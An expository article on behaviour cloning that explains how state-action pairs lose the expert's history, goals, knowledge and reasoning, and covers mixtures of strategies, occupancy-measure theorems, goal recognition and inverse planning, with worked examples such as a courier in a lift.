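# Partial information in behaviour cloning: why single actions do not reveal the strategy behind them

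## What behaviour cloning records and what it leaves out

Behaviour cloning trains a model to act from records of an expert, a person or program that already does the task well. The expert performs the task many times while a log records each situation and the action that followed. The model, called the clone, learns to predict the action from the situation. Nobody has to write rules for the task or a score that measures success at it. The method goes back at least to the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN among the field's first successes: its network had a single hidden layer of five units, and it drove across North America.

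The same survey divides imitation learning into methods that copy behaviour directly, as cloning does, and methods that try to recover the hidden objectives behind it. The division matters because two experts with quite different objectives can produce logs of single actions that look the same.

### From a trajectory to loose pairs

The state, written s, is the full condition of the environment at one moment. An observation is the part of the state that the model receives, such as a camera image. An action, written a, is what the expert or the clone does next. A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states and actions in one episode, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Where the model receives only observations, they replace s in everything below.

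Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the usual recipe. Collect the expert's trajectories, flatten them into one pile of state-action pairs, shuffle the pile, and cut it into small batches. Then adjust the policy, batch by batch, to reduce the average over all recorded pairs of

−log π(a|s).

This is the cloning loss. A pair adds nothing to it if the clone gave the expert's action a probability of 1, about 0.69 if the clone gave it one half, and about 4.6 if the clone gave it one in a hundred. (For continuous actions, such as steering angles, Santana uses the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.) The derivation treats every pair as independent of the others, and Santana acknowledges that this ignores the links between consecutive actions.

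Take a courier with two parcels for a block of flats, and a body camera that logs where she is and what she does. One round, as a trajectory:

(lobby, enter lift) → (lift, press 2) → (door on 2, deliver and return) → (lift, press 4) → (door on 4, deliver and return) → (lift, press 0)

The same round as loose pairs:

(lift, press 4); (door on 4, deliver and return); (lift, press 0); (lobby, enter lift); (door on 2, deliver and return); (lift, press 2)

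The recorded pairs do not show which button the courier pressed first. The best a clone can do in the lift is to give each of the three buttons a probability of one third. This average over the courier's different intentions is called the marginal policy. Its loss over the six pairs is about 0.55, and a thousand more recordings of the same round would not lower it. When the clone runs in the building, it picks a button at random each time it is in the lift, so it repeats the courier's round about one time in 27.

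Shuffling the pairs loses useful information only when the state lacks something that the expert's choice depended on. If the camera also recorded the floor display above the buttons, the three lift pairs would become (lift at 0, press 2), (lift at 2, press 4) and (lift at 4, press 0), and a clone could learn the round perfectly from pairs in any order. The hidden strategy, z, is whatever guides the expert's actions over time but is absent from the pair. In the lift without a display, z is the plan "2, then 4, then home" together with how far the courier has got with it.

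### Four things a pair can lack

The variable z can stand for the expert's history, goal, private knowledge or computation. A pair can lack any of these, and a method that makes up for one can be useless for another.

The first thing a state-action pair can leave out is history. A cook adds no salt to the soup because he salted it ten minutes ago, but a photograph of the pot would look the same if he hadn't. The natural remedy is to give the model the past along with the present. This hardly changes the form of the loss. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the state s with the whole trajectory so far.

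Past observations may not reveal the goal behind an action. A driver turns left at a fork because of where she is going, but if she has just set out, her route so far doesn't indicate her destination. Someone has to give the model the goal, or the model has to infer it from the available evidence.

Private knowledge is whatever the expert knew that the log did not capture. Suppose a commuter walks past the nearest entrance to the station because a friend has texted her that it is shut. A street camera records her walk but not the text. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes unrecorded variables that the expert can see, which are privileged information, from those hidden from the expert too, which create misleading correlations in the record. A model that reads the trajectory so far can sometimes infer the privileged information from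 the expert's behaviour. But a clone that has to act before any clue arrives must gather the information itself, for instance by walking up to the entrance and looking. The commuter never demonstrated this because she already knew the entrance was shut, so the clone's training must also cover how to act without that knowledge.

Finally, behaviour cloning leaves out the expert's computation. If a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then moves a knight, the recorded pair contains the full board and the move, but not the thinking. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) point out that many of the experts imitated in machine learning are search programs, and that cloning keeps only the result of the search. Their remedy, procedure cloning, trains the model to reproduce the intermediate steps before it gives the action.

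Missing computation differs from missing history, goals or knowledge. When any of those three is missing, the same input goes with several correct actions, and no amount of data or model size will enable the clone to determine which is right in a given case. The chess player's move follows from the board, assuming she would play the same move again. A large enough clone with enough games could in principle learn the mapping, but it is very hard to learn from moves alone. So a log of the commuter's reasoning does little for a clone that never gets the text message, and a longer record of past positions does not supply the chess player's calculation.

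### Language models as clones

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on example answers written by people or other models. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that this step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how the terms correspond. The state is the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is −log π of the token that the expert wrote. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also treats pre-training as behaviour cloning, where the "expert" is whoever wrote the training text.

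Text has a major advantage over the body camera because the model receives every earlier token, in order, each time it predicts the next. If the courier had typed her movements into a running document, a clone trained on that document would have had her earlier visit to the second floor in its input.

Behaviour cloning does not record the writer's aims, knowledge or reasoning. For example, a customer-support agent might look up an order in a database and type "your refund will arrive on Thursday". The transcript contains the customer's question and the agent's reply, but not the lookup. A model trained on many such transcripts lowers its loss by naming plausible days, even though it has no database to consult.

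Reasoning goes missing in much the same way. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed end product of a longer thought process. In its experiments, a model with 1.1 billion parameters solved 5.7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark after further training on mathematical web pages. The same model solved 25.4% when GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had first added to the pages the background knowledge and steps that the writers had presumably skipped. Most of this gain did not depend on reconstructing the writers' thoughts, since training on pages rewritten in a step-by-step style raised the score to 19.4%. The added thoughts were also guesses, but they evidently helped. Fine-tuning data can include the missing steps from the start if whoever prepares it writes down the reasoning along with the answer.

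*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training language models, says that the model learns to copy the expert's path but does not learn why the path was good. This accurately describes what the loss trains the model to do, but it may understate what a model can learn. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates an argument by Andreas that the most efficient way to compress a large body of text may involve encoding the beliefs and intentions of the people who wrote it. Similarly, storing the rule "the primes below 20" takes less space than storing 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19. So although the prefix does not state the expert's aims, it may contain traces of them.

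### Compounding error is a different failure

Cloning has a better-known weakness, compounding error, which is easy to confuse with missing information. Small mistakes lead the clone to states that the expert never visited, and the mistakes grow. Suppose a clone learns to drive from a careful driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. A slight misjudgement takes the car ten centimetres to the right, where the training data are thin. The clone steers a little worse there, which takes it further right, where the data are thinner still. Language models have their own version of this problem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that behaviour which seems robust when the model continues curated text can prove brittle when it continues its own.

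Nothing in the driving story is hidden. The camera saw all that the driver used. The difference shows in where the errors occur. In the lift, the clone is wrong on the courier's own recorded states, and stays wrong however many rounds it studies. The driving clone is nearly right on the recorded states and goes astray as it leaves them. (This makes a decent first test, though not a foolproof one: a clone that lacks information can also score well on the records by leaning on a clue that stops being reliable once the clone itself is acting.)

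Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can compound severely even when nothing is missing from the recorded state-action pairs. Their expert is a smooth function from the recorded state to a single action, and disturbances in the environment die away exponentially fast. On some tasks of this kind, any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. This happens because the clone lacks information about how the environment responds. The proof sets up two environments, each with its own expert, that cannot be told apart using the recorded data. A clone that imitates the expert closely enough will destabilise one of them. More elaborate kinds of policy can avoid this result, as can demonstrations that cover a wide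 enough spread of states.

### What theory promises when the clone can represent the expert

Behaviour cloning fares much better with discrete actions. The traditional worry is that if a clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps, it has about εH chances to go wrong, and one early error can lose up to H steps of reward, so the total loss can reach εH². Doubling the length of the task would then quadruple the worst-case loss. For many years this was the standard argument for interactive training, in which the expert corrects the clone on states the clone itself has reached.

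Foster and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the length of the task drops out. They assume that the learner chooses from a set Π of candidate policies, that the expert's own policy is in the set, and that the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R. The expert need not be optimal. If the expert is deterministic and the learner minimises the cloning loss over n recorded trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

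8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

H does not appear. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 1,530 trajectories bring the shortfall below 0.1, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. (The size of Π must not itself grow with H. In practice it need not, because one network with one set of parameters chooses the action at every step.)

The proof shows why loose pairs can be enough. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the pairs, in any order, finds the policy that makes the recorded trajectories as a whole most likely. The proof also uses the fact that, until the clone and the expert first disagree, the clone is by definition on the expert's own path. The probability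 that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the clone or the expert, and a single disagreement can lower the return by at most R.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with longer episodes. The walking figure has continuous actions, so the exponential blow-up described by Simchowitz and colleagues is a worst case and need not occur in every robot. The guarantee is weaker for experts who act partly at random, and the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n. Whether or not the expert acts partly at random, interactive training cannot do better in general without further assumptions about the policies in Π.

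All of this assumes that the expert's policy is among the policies the clone can represent, which may not hold if the clone's network is too small. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction helps in this case. A learner that can query the expert in the states it reaches only needs to be able to represent how much future reward each action brings under the expert's policy, which is often simpler than the policy itself.

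Hidden information makes the condition fail, and a larger network cannot fix this because no function can map the same input, "lift", to 2, then 4, then 0. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a teacher program with full access to a simulation can distinguish situations that look identical through the student's camera but require different actions.

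When behaviour cloning is applied to text, the state is the entire prefix, so a policy over next tokens can represent any distribution over documents, including one produced by many writers with many undisclosed aims. The condition can therefore hold, and the "expert" that the model clones is then the average of the writers who might have produced the text so far. The guarantee applies to any score that depends on the text alone, so it does not cover whether Thursday was the right day for this particular customer.

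## What a clone learns when several strategies are mixed

The marginal policy, which the clone in the courier's lift learned, has an exact form. Suppose the expert follows the policy π_z(a|s) when acting under strategy z. Take every recorded visit to one state s, and let p(z|s) be the share of those visits that happened under strategy z. The fraction of visits on which the expert took action a is then

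π(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) π_z(a|s),

where the sum runs over the strategies. The cloning loss leads straight to this policy, because the average of −log π(a|s) over the visits to s is lowest when the clone's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, use the same formula and stress that the policy it describes is fictitious. Nobody follows it until somebody clones the expert.

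The weights p(z|s) depend on the number of visits rather than the number of episodes, so a slow strategy weighs more than a fast one. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained clones on recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm. In one training set, half the recordings came from experienced operators and half from inexperienced ones. The inexperienced operators' recordings were 1.93 times as long on average, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences.

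### Averaging the actions themselves

The formula above averages probabilities, but a clone trained on squared error averages the actions themselves, which is worse. Suppose a robot cart is heading for a pillar, and half the demonstrators steered left (−1) while half steered right (+1). Predicting −1 gives a squared error of 0 on half the examples and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting +1 gives the same average. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1 on every example, so the clone minimizes its loss by steering straight into the pillar.

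In the courier's lift, a clone trained with squared error on the floor numbers would learn the average of 2, 4 and 0, which is 2. It would press 2 on every ride and never reach the fourth floor or go home.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, call this mode averaging, and in their navigation task it sometimes drove a clone into an obstacle. They also observe that there are several good actions to choose from only at certain moments, such as at junctions. Along most of a route there is one sensible action, and averaging nearly identical actions does no harm.

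With buttons or words, a model can simply give each option its own probability. Steering angles and arm movements need something more elaborate. One solution is the diffusion policy, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the robot's observation. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in repeated small steps until a clean action remains. Different random starts can end at different actions, so the same observation can lead left on one run and right on another. Chi and colleagues tested this on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From a position where it could go round the block on either side, their policy went left and right about equally often, and it kept to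 one side within each run. (Keeping to one side depends on predicting several actions together, which a later section takes up.)

*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQ-BeT, which achieves a similar result by turning movements into discrete codes. It first learns two short lists of codes. The nearest entry in the first list gives a movement's rough type, and an entry from the second refines it. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then predicts a probability for each code from the recent observations, and a final output adds a small continuous correction. The model can therefore give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, and none to the movements in between. On a real robot that had to close a fridge and a toaster oven, VQ-BeT closed them in different orders on different runs. In a simulated kitchen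 it completed 3.66 of 4 tasks on average, against 0.18 for a plain clone.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case that the handling of several possible actions does not explain the whole gap. It compared regression, which predicts a single action by minimising squared error, with flow models, close relatives of diffusion policies, across 28 benchmarks. When both used the same network designs, most of the difference vanished, and what remained was concentrated in tasks that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another. In another test, the robot carried out the average of 64 samples from a flow model. If the samples had been split between left and right, the average should have failed badly, but on Push-T the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

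Pan and colleagues think squared error did little damage because the data were sparse. A robot's observation contains many numbers, and a few hundred demonstrations hardly ever include two different actions at nearly the same observation. The regression model can therefore learn to go left at one position and right a centimetre away. It completed the simulated kitchen tasks in about as many different orders as the flow model did. But their illustration shows that when the data contain two behaviours at the same state, regression averages them, as the arithmetic implies.

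The evidence doesn't quite rule out a role for mixed strategies. In one test, the flow model succeeded 78% of the time when trained on human demonstrations, compared with 58% for regression. When they were trained on demonstrations from a deterministic policy, the rates were 72% and 64%. The gap fell from 20 points to 8, so hidden variety in the human data may have contributed to the flow model's advantage.

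The choice of error measure also complicates the comparison. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the robot model OpenVLA-OFT had similar success on a standard set of tasks whether it used a diffusion output or regression on absolute error. Absolute error is lowest at the median, not the mean. If 60% of the demonstrators steered right, the single prediction with the lowest absolute error is a full right turn, which misses the pillar.

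Avoiding averaging solves only part of the problem. A perfect diffusion policy in the courier's lift would always press a real button that she might have pressed. But it would still have no information about where she is in her round, so it would reproduce the round no more often than the original clone did.

### The same averages from a policy without memory

Repeating the round may not be what matters, though. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy, however it uses the past, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure μ(s,a), the expected number of times in an episode that a policy takes action a in state s. The main condition is a technical form of finiteness, which holds whenever episodes have finite expected length. An expert who draws a strategy at the start of each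 episode and sticks to it counts as a history-dependent policy, so the theorem covers mixtures too.

The matching policy is easy to write down. Let μ(s) be the expected number of visits to s, whatever the action. Then

π̃(a|s) = μ(s,a) / μ(s).

This is the marginal policy, the fraction of visits to s on which the expert takes a. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning learns this policy.

The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. Every visit to a state s′ is either the start of an episode or an arrival from somewhere else. So

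μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + Σ μ(s,a) P(s′|s,a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Now replace μ(s,a) with μ(s) π̃(a|s), which is true by definition. The expert's history has dropped out of the equation, and what is left is the same balance that the memoryless policy's own visits must satisfy. Starting from p₀ and following the memoryless policy one step at a time adds up to the same totals, as long as the visits still to come shrink to nothing.

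If each step earns a reward r(s,a), an episode's expected reward is the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a). Equal occupancy therefore means equal expected reward.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has a single state, s, and two actions, "press" to continue the episode and "stop" to end it. The expert always presses nine times and then stops. Its log for one episode contains nine pairs of (s, press) and one of (s, stop), so the clone learns to stop with probability 0.1 at each step. On average, the clone presses 0.9/0.1 = 9 times before stopping, the same number as the expert.

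The clone's individual episodes rarely match the expert's. The clone makes exactly nine presses with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. It stops without pressing at all 10% of the time, and it presses more than twenty times about 11% of the time.

The visit-based weights are essential here. If we add a second expert who stops at once and record one episode from each, the log has nine presses and two stops. A clone then stops with probability 2/11 and presses 4.5 times on average, halfway between the experts' averages of nine and zero. Averaging the two experts' policies directly, with equal weight, would instead give a stopping probability of (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and an average of about 0.8 presses. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, draw the same distinction between averaging occupancy measures and averaging policies, and show that averaging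 policies can perform much worse.

### When the loss is harmless

Losing the strategy does not lower the average reward if the model sees the full state, the reward adds up over steps and doesn't depend on z, and the data are unlimited. If any of these conditions fails, losing the strategy can lower the average reward.

A caretaker fetches a key from a drawer off the hall, returns to the hall, and unlocks a door on the other side. The camera doesn't show whether she is holding the key. Her log has one trip from the hall to the drawer and one to the door, so the clone chooses between them with equal probability each time it is in the hall. Half the time it tries the door first, without the key, and has to come back. Once it has the key, it may return to the drawer. On average it makes two trips to the drawer and two to the door, while she made one of each. The counts differ because what happens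 at the door depends on whether the clone has the key, which the recorded state leaves out.

The courier's clone visits each door once per round on average, as the theorem implies, but a second visit to the same door delivers nothing. The clone has a 50% chance of pressing 2 at least once before it presses 0, and the same chance of pressing 4. It therefore delivers one parcel per round on average, while the courier delivers two.

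A clone that matches the expert on a reward that adds up over steps can do much worse on one that doesn't. If every press earns a euro, the nine-press expert and its clone both earn nine euros on average. If the presses are a code that opens a safe only when there are exactly nine, the expert succeeds every time and the clone about 3.9% of the time. Including the number of presses so far in the state would make this reward additive again, but the clone could then see the count that was hidden from it and copy the expert exactly.

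Discounting causes a less obvious problem. Many tasks multiply each reward by γ, a number a little below 1, for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. The theorem still holds, but Laroche and colleagues note that the matching policy now depends on γ, and that learning it requires weighting each recorded pair by γ to the power of its time step. Ordinary cloning weights every pair equally. With γ = 0.9, the expert's nine presses are worth about 6.1, while the ordinary clone, which stops with probability 0.1, gets about 4.7. A clone trained on the weighted pairs would stop with probability 0.06 and match the expert's total.

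The dependence on z is probably the condition that fails most often in practice. For example, half of a driver's passengers ask to go to the airport and half to the harbour. The log records the fork in the road and which way she turns, but not the request. The clone turns left half the time and right half the time, so its occupancy measure is the same as hers. But because its turns don't depend on the request, it takes only half the passengers where they wanted to go, while she took all of them.

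When demand is unequal, copying the expert's frequencies satisfies fewer passengers than always choosing the most common destination. If 90% of passengers want the airport, the clone goes there at random 90% of the time and satisfies 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Always going to the airport would satisfy 90%.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues look at a related case, in which the experts pursue different objectives and a clone learns from all of them together. Their example again has one state. Action 1 scores (1, 0) on two objectives, action 2 scores (0, 1), and action 3 scores 5/6 on both. One expert always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2. The clone takes each of these actions half the time, so it averages 1/2 per step on each objective. A policy that always takes action 3 does better on both, and training the clone on more data would not change that.

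This doesn't contradict the occupancy theorem, since choosing an expert by coin toss would also give one half on each objective. The theorem guarantees only that the clone does as well as the experts do on average. When the experts have different objectives, that average may be unacceptable to both. To address this, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues train a separate clone for each expert, but share the data from states in which the experts never disagreed. This requires a record of which expert produced which data.

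The remaining assumption is unlimited data. Guo and colleagues trained a robot to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. It needed about 62 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to match the success rate it reached with 40 from experienced ones. If each demonstration had been as useful in an equal mix of the two groups as in its own group, about 49 would have been enough, but it took about 55, or 13% more. When the robot had more time, clones trained on 100 mixed demonstrations even did slightly worse than those trained on 100 from the inexperienced group alone, succeeding 47% of the time against 52%.

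Averaging of actions is unlikely to explain this, because their clones could represent several possible actions and also used recent observations. The slower recordings filled more of the training data, but that isn't the full explanation, since the penalty remained when training drew every recording equally often. Guo and colleagues don't identify the cause. Their result does suggest that a mixture can be harder to learn from than its parts, whether or not their average is useful. The proportions also matter. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) reports that shrinking one behaviour's share of a fixed number of demonstrations significantly affects how well a clone learns each behaviour.

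### Mixing strategies on purpose

Zhan and colleagues asked whether an expert could mix strategies so that cloning fails, in order to protect a policy's owners from copycats. They trained two policies together as an adversarial policy ensemble. In each episode, one of the two, picked at random, acts from start to finish. Training raised the ensemble's expected reward while lowering the expected reward of the marginal policy that a clone would learn from it.

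The test was a ten-by-ten grid with a goal in one corner and a reward of −1 per step. The best possible policy averages about −9 from a random start. The adversarial ensemble averaged −16.24, so protecting it against imitation lowered its own reward. A clone trained on a million of its state-action pairs averaged −44.27. Zhan and colleagues also cloned pairs of policies that performed about as well as the ensemble but weren't trained against imitation. Those pairs averaged −16.74 and their clones −16.67, so mixing policies did not by itself make the clones worse.

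The adversarial result seems to contradict the occupancy theorem, by which the clone should also have scored −16.24. The clone observes its exact position on the grid, the reward is a sum over steps, both policies have the same goal corner, and a million pairs is plenty for a hundred squares.

The loophole seems to be the 100-step limit that Zhan and colleagues applied when they calculated the scores. Their maps show squares right beside the goal with the worst possible score, where a policy that starts there almost never leaves. With the limit, the ensemble loses 100 points in each of the few episodes that begin in such a trap. Without it, the wait would be practically endless and the ensemble's average would be terrible. The limit also means that the reward no longer adds up in the way the theorem requires, because whether a step is penalised depends on how many steps came before it, and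 the clone can't see that number. This matters in practice because real tasks often have deadlines.

The protection also depends on the clone having no memory. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues gave the clone a network that used the trajectory so far to guess which of the two policies was acting. Training then produced either good ensembles or bad ones, and in both cases the clone did about as well as the ensemble.

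## How much an action can reveal about a strategy

The marginal policy uses the strategies to work out how often each action occurs. An observer can also reason in the opposite direction, from an action back to the strategy behind it. If the observer knows how common each strategy z is in state s, and how each one acts there, then Bayes' rule gives

P(z|s,a) ∝ P(z|s) π_z(a|s).

The sign ∝ means the results still need to be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. P(z|s) is the observer's belief before the action a, and P(z|s,a), the posterior, is the belief after it. Suppose two strategies are equally likely at first, and the expert takes an action that is nine times as likely under the first strategy as under the second. The posterior for the first strategy rises from 0.5 to 0.90. A second action of this kind raises it to 0.988, and a third to 0.9986. But if an action is equally likely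 under both strategies, the posterior stays at 0.5, even after a thousand such actions.

Most recorded actions are probably uninformative, since strategies tend to differ only at places like the junctions in Jia and colleagues' navigation task. Informative actions can also mislead, because an expert who turns left 90% of the time still sometimes turns right, and each right turn shifts the posterior away from the expert's actual strategy.

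Adding up the evidence in this way requires knowing which actions belong to the same episode. For example, the nine-press expert and its clone both press in nine out of ten recorded pairs, so no number of pairs would tell them apart unless the pairs were grouped by episode. A whole episode would help, because nine presses followed by a stop is certain for the expert but has a probability of 3.9% for the clone. One such episode therefore favours the expert by 26 to 1, and two favour it by 666 to 1. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, encounter the same problem when training imitators to learn an expert's changing intentions (covered in a later section), because models with different intentions can have the same occupancy measure.

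### How long a goal can stay hidden

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced worst-case distinctiveness, a measure of how long an agent can act without revealing its goal. A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it could begin a shortest route to at least two different goals, and the worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence.

An agent on a grid starts at (0,0), moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and is heading for either (4,4) or (−4,4). A shortest route to either goal has four steps up and four sideways, in any order. The sideways steps go right for (4,4) and left for (−4,4), so a single one reveals the goal. But the upward steps are the same for both goals, and the agent can take all four first, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

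The worst case is rare if the agent isn't trying to hide its goal. There are 70 shortest routes to each goal, and only one starts with four upward steps. An agent that picks one of the 70 at random takes an average of 0.8 upward steps before its first sideways one. An agent that wants to hide its goal can choose the route that goes straight up first, which is no longer than the others. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers both designs that aim for this kind of privacy and designs that aim for transparency.

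Keren and colleagues wanted actions to reveal goals sooner. In their example, an airport hall has one entrance and separate gates for domestic and international flights, and passengers can also take four steps before their destination becomes clear. One well-placed barrier reduces the four steps to zero without lengthening the shortest walk to either gate. On the grid, a wall directly above the starting square would do the same, since the first step would have to be left or right.

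The original measure assumes that the agent always takes a shortest route, that actions have predictable results, and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) drops the first assumption. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* drops the last, and counts the steps an agent can take before the visible part of its path reveals the goal. If the observer of the grid sees only upward moves, the agent can take all eight steps of its trip without revealing its goal.

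Under worst-case distinctiveness, a goal counts as hidden as long as any other goal remains possible, however unlikely. Suppose there is a third goal at (0,4), directly above the start. Four upward steps are still consistent with all three goals, so the measure is still 4. But an agent heading for (0,4) always goes up, while one that chooses at random among the shortest routes to a corner goes up first only half the time. If the three goals are equally likely initially, the posterior probability of (0,4) is 0.5 after one upward step, 0.7 after two, 0.875 after three and 0.97 after four.

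### Inverse planning

Those posteriors depended on an assumption about how the agent chooses its route. In general, the observer needs to know π_z for every candidate goal, and a log rarely contains enough examples to estimate it directly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compute it instead. They assume that the agent plans its actions, work out what it would do under each goal, and apply Bayes' rule to find the goal:

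P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) P(goal | environment).

Their planner favours low-cost routes but makes mistakes. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal, and β sets how consistently the agent picks the best action. In a corridor with a goal at each end and a cost of 1 per step, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, one out and one back. A step to the right is therefore e^(2β) times as likely from an agent heading for the right-hand goal as from one heading for the left. This ratio is 7.4 when β = 1, but only 1.2 when β = 0.1. So an observer who misjudges β will also misjudge how much the agent's steps reveal about its goal.

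Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and paused each animation to ask how likely each goal was. In one layout, the dot had to go round a wall to reach either A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall and turned towards one of them. When the wall had a gap in it, the dot made the same moves, but people gave B a much lower probability while it was still on its way round, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

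The inference also depends on which kinds of goals the observer allows for. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If the observer assumes she has a single fixed goal, she must be moving erratically. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind, and if she can run errands on the way, she may have just posted a letter. In this experiment, the model in which goals can change fitted the participants' ratings best.

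Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, did inverse planning with ordinary planning software. For each goal, the software finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first plan's cost minus the second's, the odds that an agent with this goal would take the observed actions are exp(−βΔ).

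On the grid with three goals, reaching (0,4) takes four steps if the agent starts by going up and six if it doesn't, so Δ = −2. With β = 1, the probability of going up is 0.88. For the corner goals, the shortest plan takes eight steps either way, so Δ = 0 and the probability is 0.5. The posterior for (0,4) is then 0.47 after one upward step. Further upward steps don't change any of these step counts, so the posterior is still 0.47 after four, compared with 0.97 in the earlier calculation.

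The discrepancy comes from an approximation that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. Their formula compares only the best plan on each side and ignores the number of equally good plans, so the one corner route that starts with four upward steps counts as much as the 69 that don't. This matters little when the best plans are unique or when one side's best plan is better than the other's. On the grid, the more accurate answer depends on how the agent chooses between equally short routes, which can't be inferred from its four upward steps.

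The method still did well in tests. In one, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the correct word was always among those the method ranked most likely. When the observer saw 10% of the actions, an average of six words tied as most likely. The average fell to 2.2 with half the actions and 1.1 with all of them.

### Judging one action at a time

For comparison, Baker and colleagues also included a simpler rule, under which the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. This rule uses only the latest action. They derived it as an extreme case of the model with changing goals, where the agent may pick a new goal after every step. If goals last longer, the rule leaves out useful evidence from earlier actions.

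A reviewer who judges actions one at a time does the same. Suppose 1% of a company's suppliers are committing fraud, and a clerk checks the invoices. Each invoice from one supplier looks slightly odd, in a way that is 1.2 times as likely from a fraudster as from an honest supplier. One such invoice raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 1.2%, which is hardly enough to justify a follow-up. Forty of them together raise it to 94%, but a clerk who judges each invoice without considering the earlier ones will put the probability at 1.2% every time.

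(This assumes that the oddities are independent of each other once we know whether the supplier is honest. If they all come from the same faulty template, the 40 invoices are worth little more than one.)

Looking at the whole file doesn't always help. A fraudster can begin with invoices that an honest supplier would be just as likely to send, like the agent on the grid that goes straight up first. The file then gives no evidence of fraud until the fraudster behaves differently from an honest supplier, and some of the money may be gone by then.

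### When only a new situation helps

On the grid with two corner goals, the ambiguity ends by the fifth step, but some ambiguities remain however long one watches. Suppose a man walks to work through a park each morning, and the park is both the quickest route and the one with the most trees. Watching him for a thousand mornings will not show whether he is in a hurry or likes trees. If the park were closed one morning and he had to choose between a fast main road and a slow leafy lane, his choice might show which. The gap in the wall had the same effect in the maze experiment because it gave the two goals different best routes.

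In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what an observer cannot determine about an expert's goal from its behaviour, given unlimited data from one environment and knowledge of how the expert plans. They represent the goal as a reward R(s,a,s′), which can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state s and action a.

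Some changes to R never affect behaviour. One of them, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward with

R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Rewards at that later step are discounted by another factor of γ, so the two terms cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices can't change it because they don't affect the starting state.

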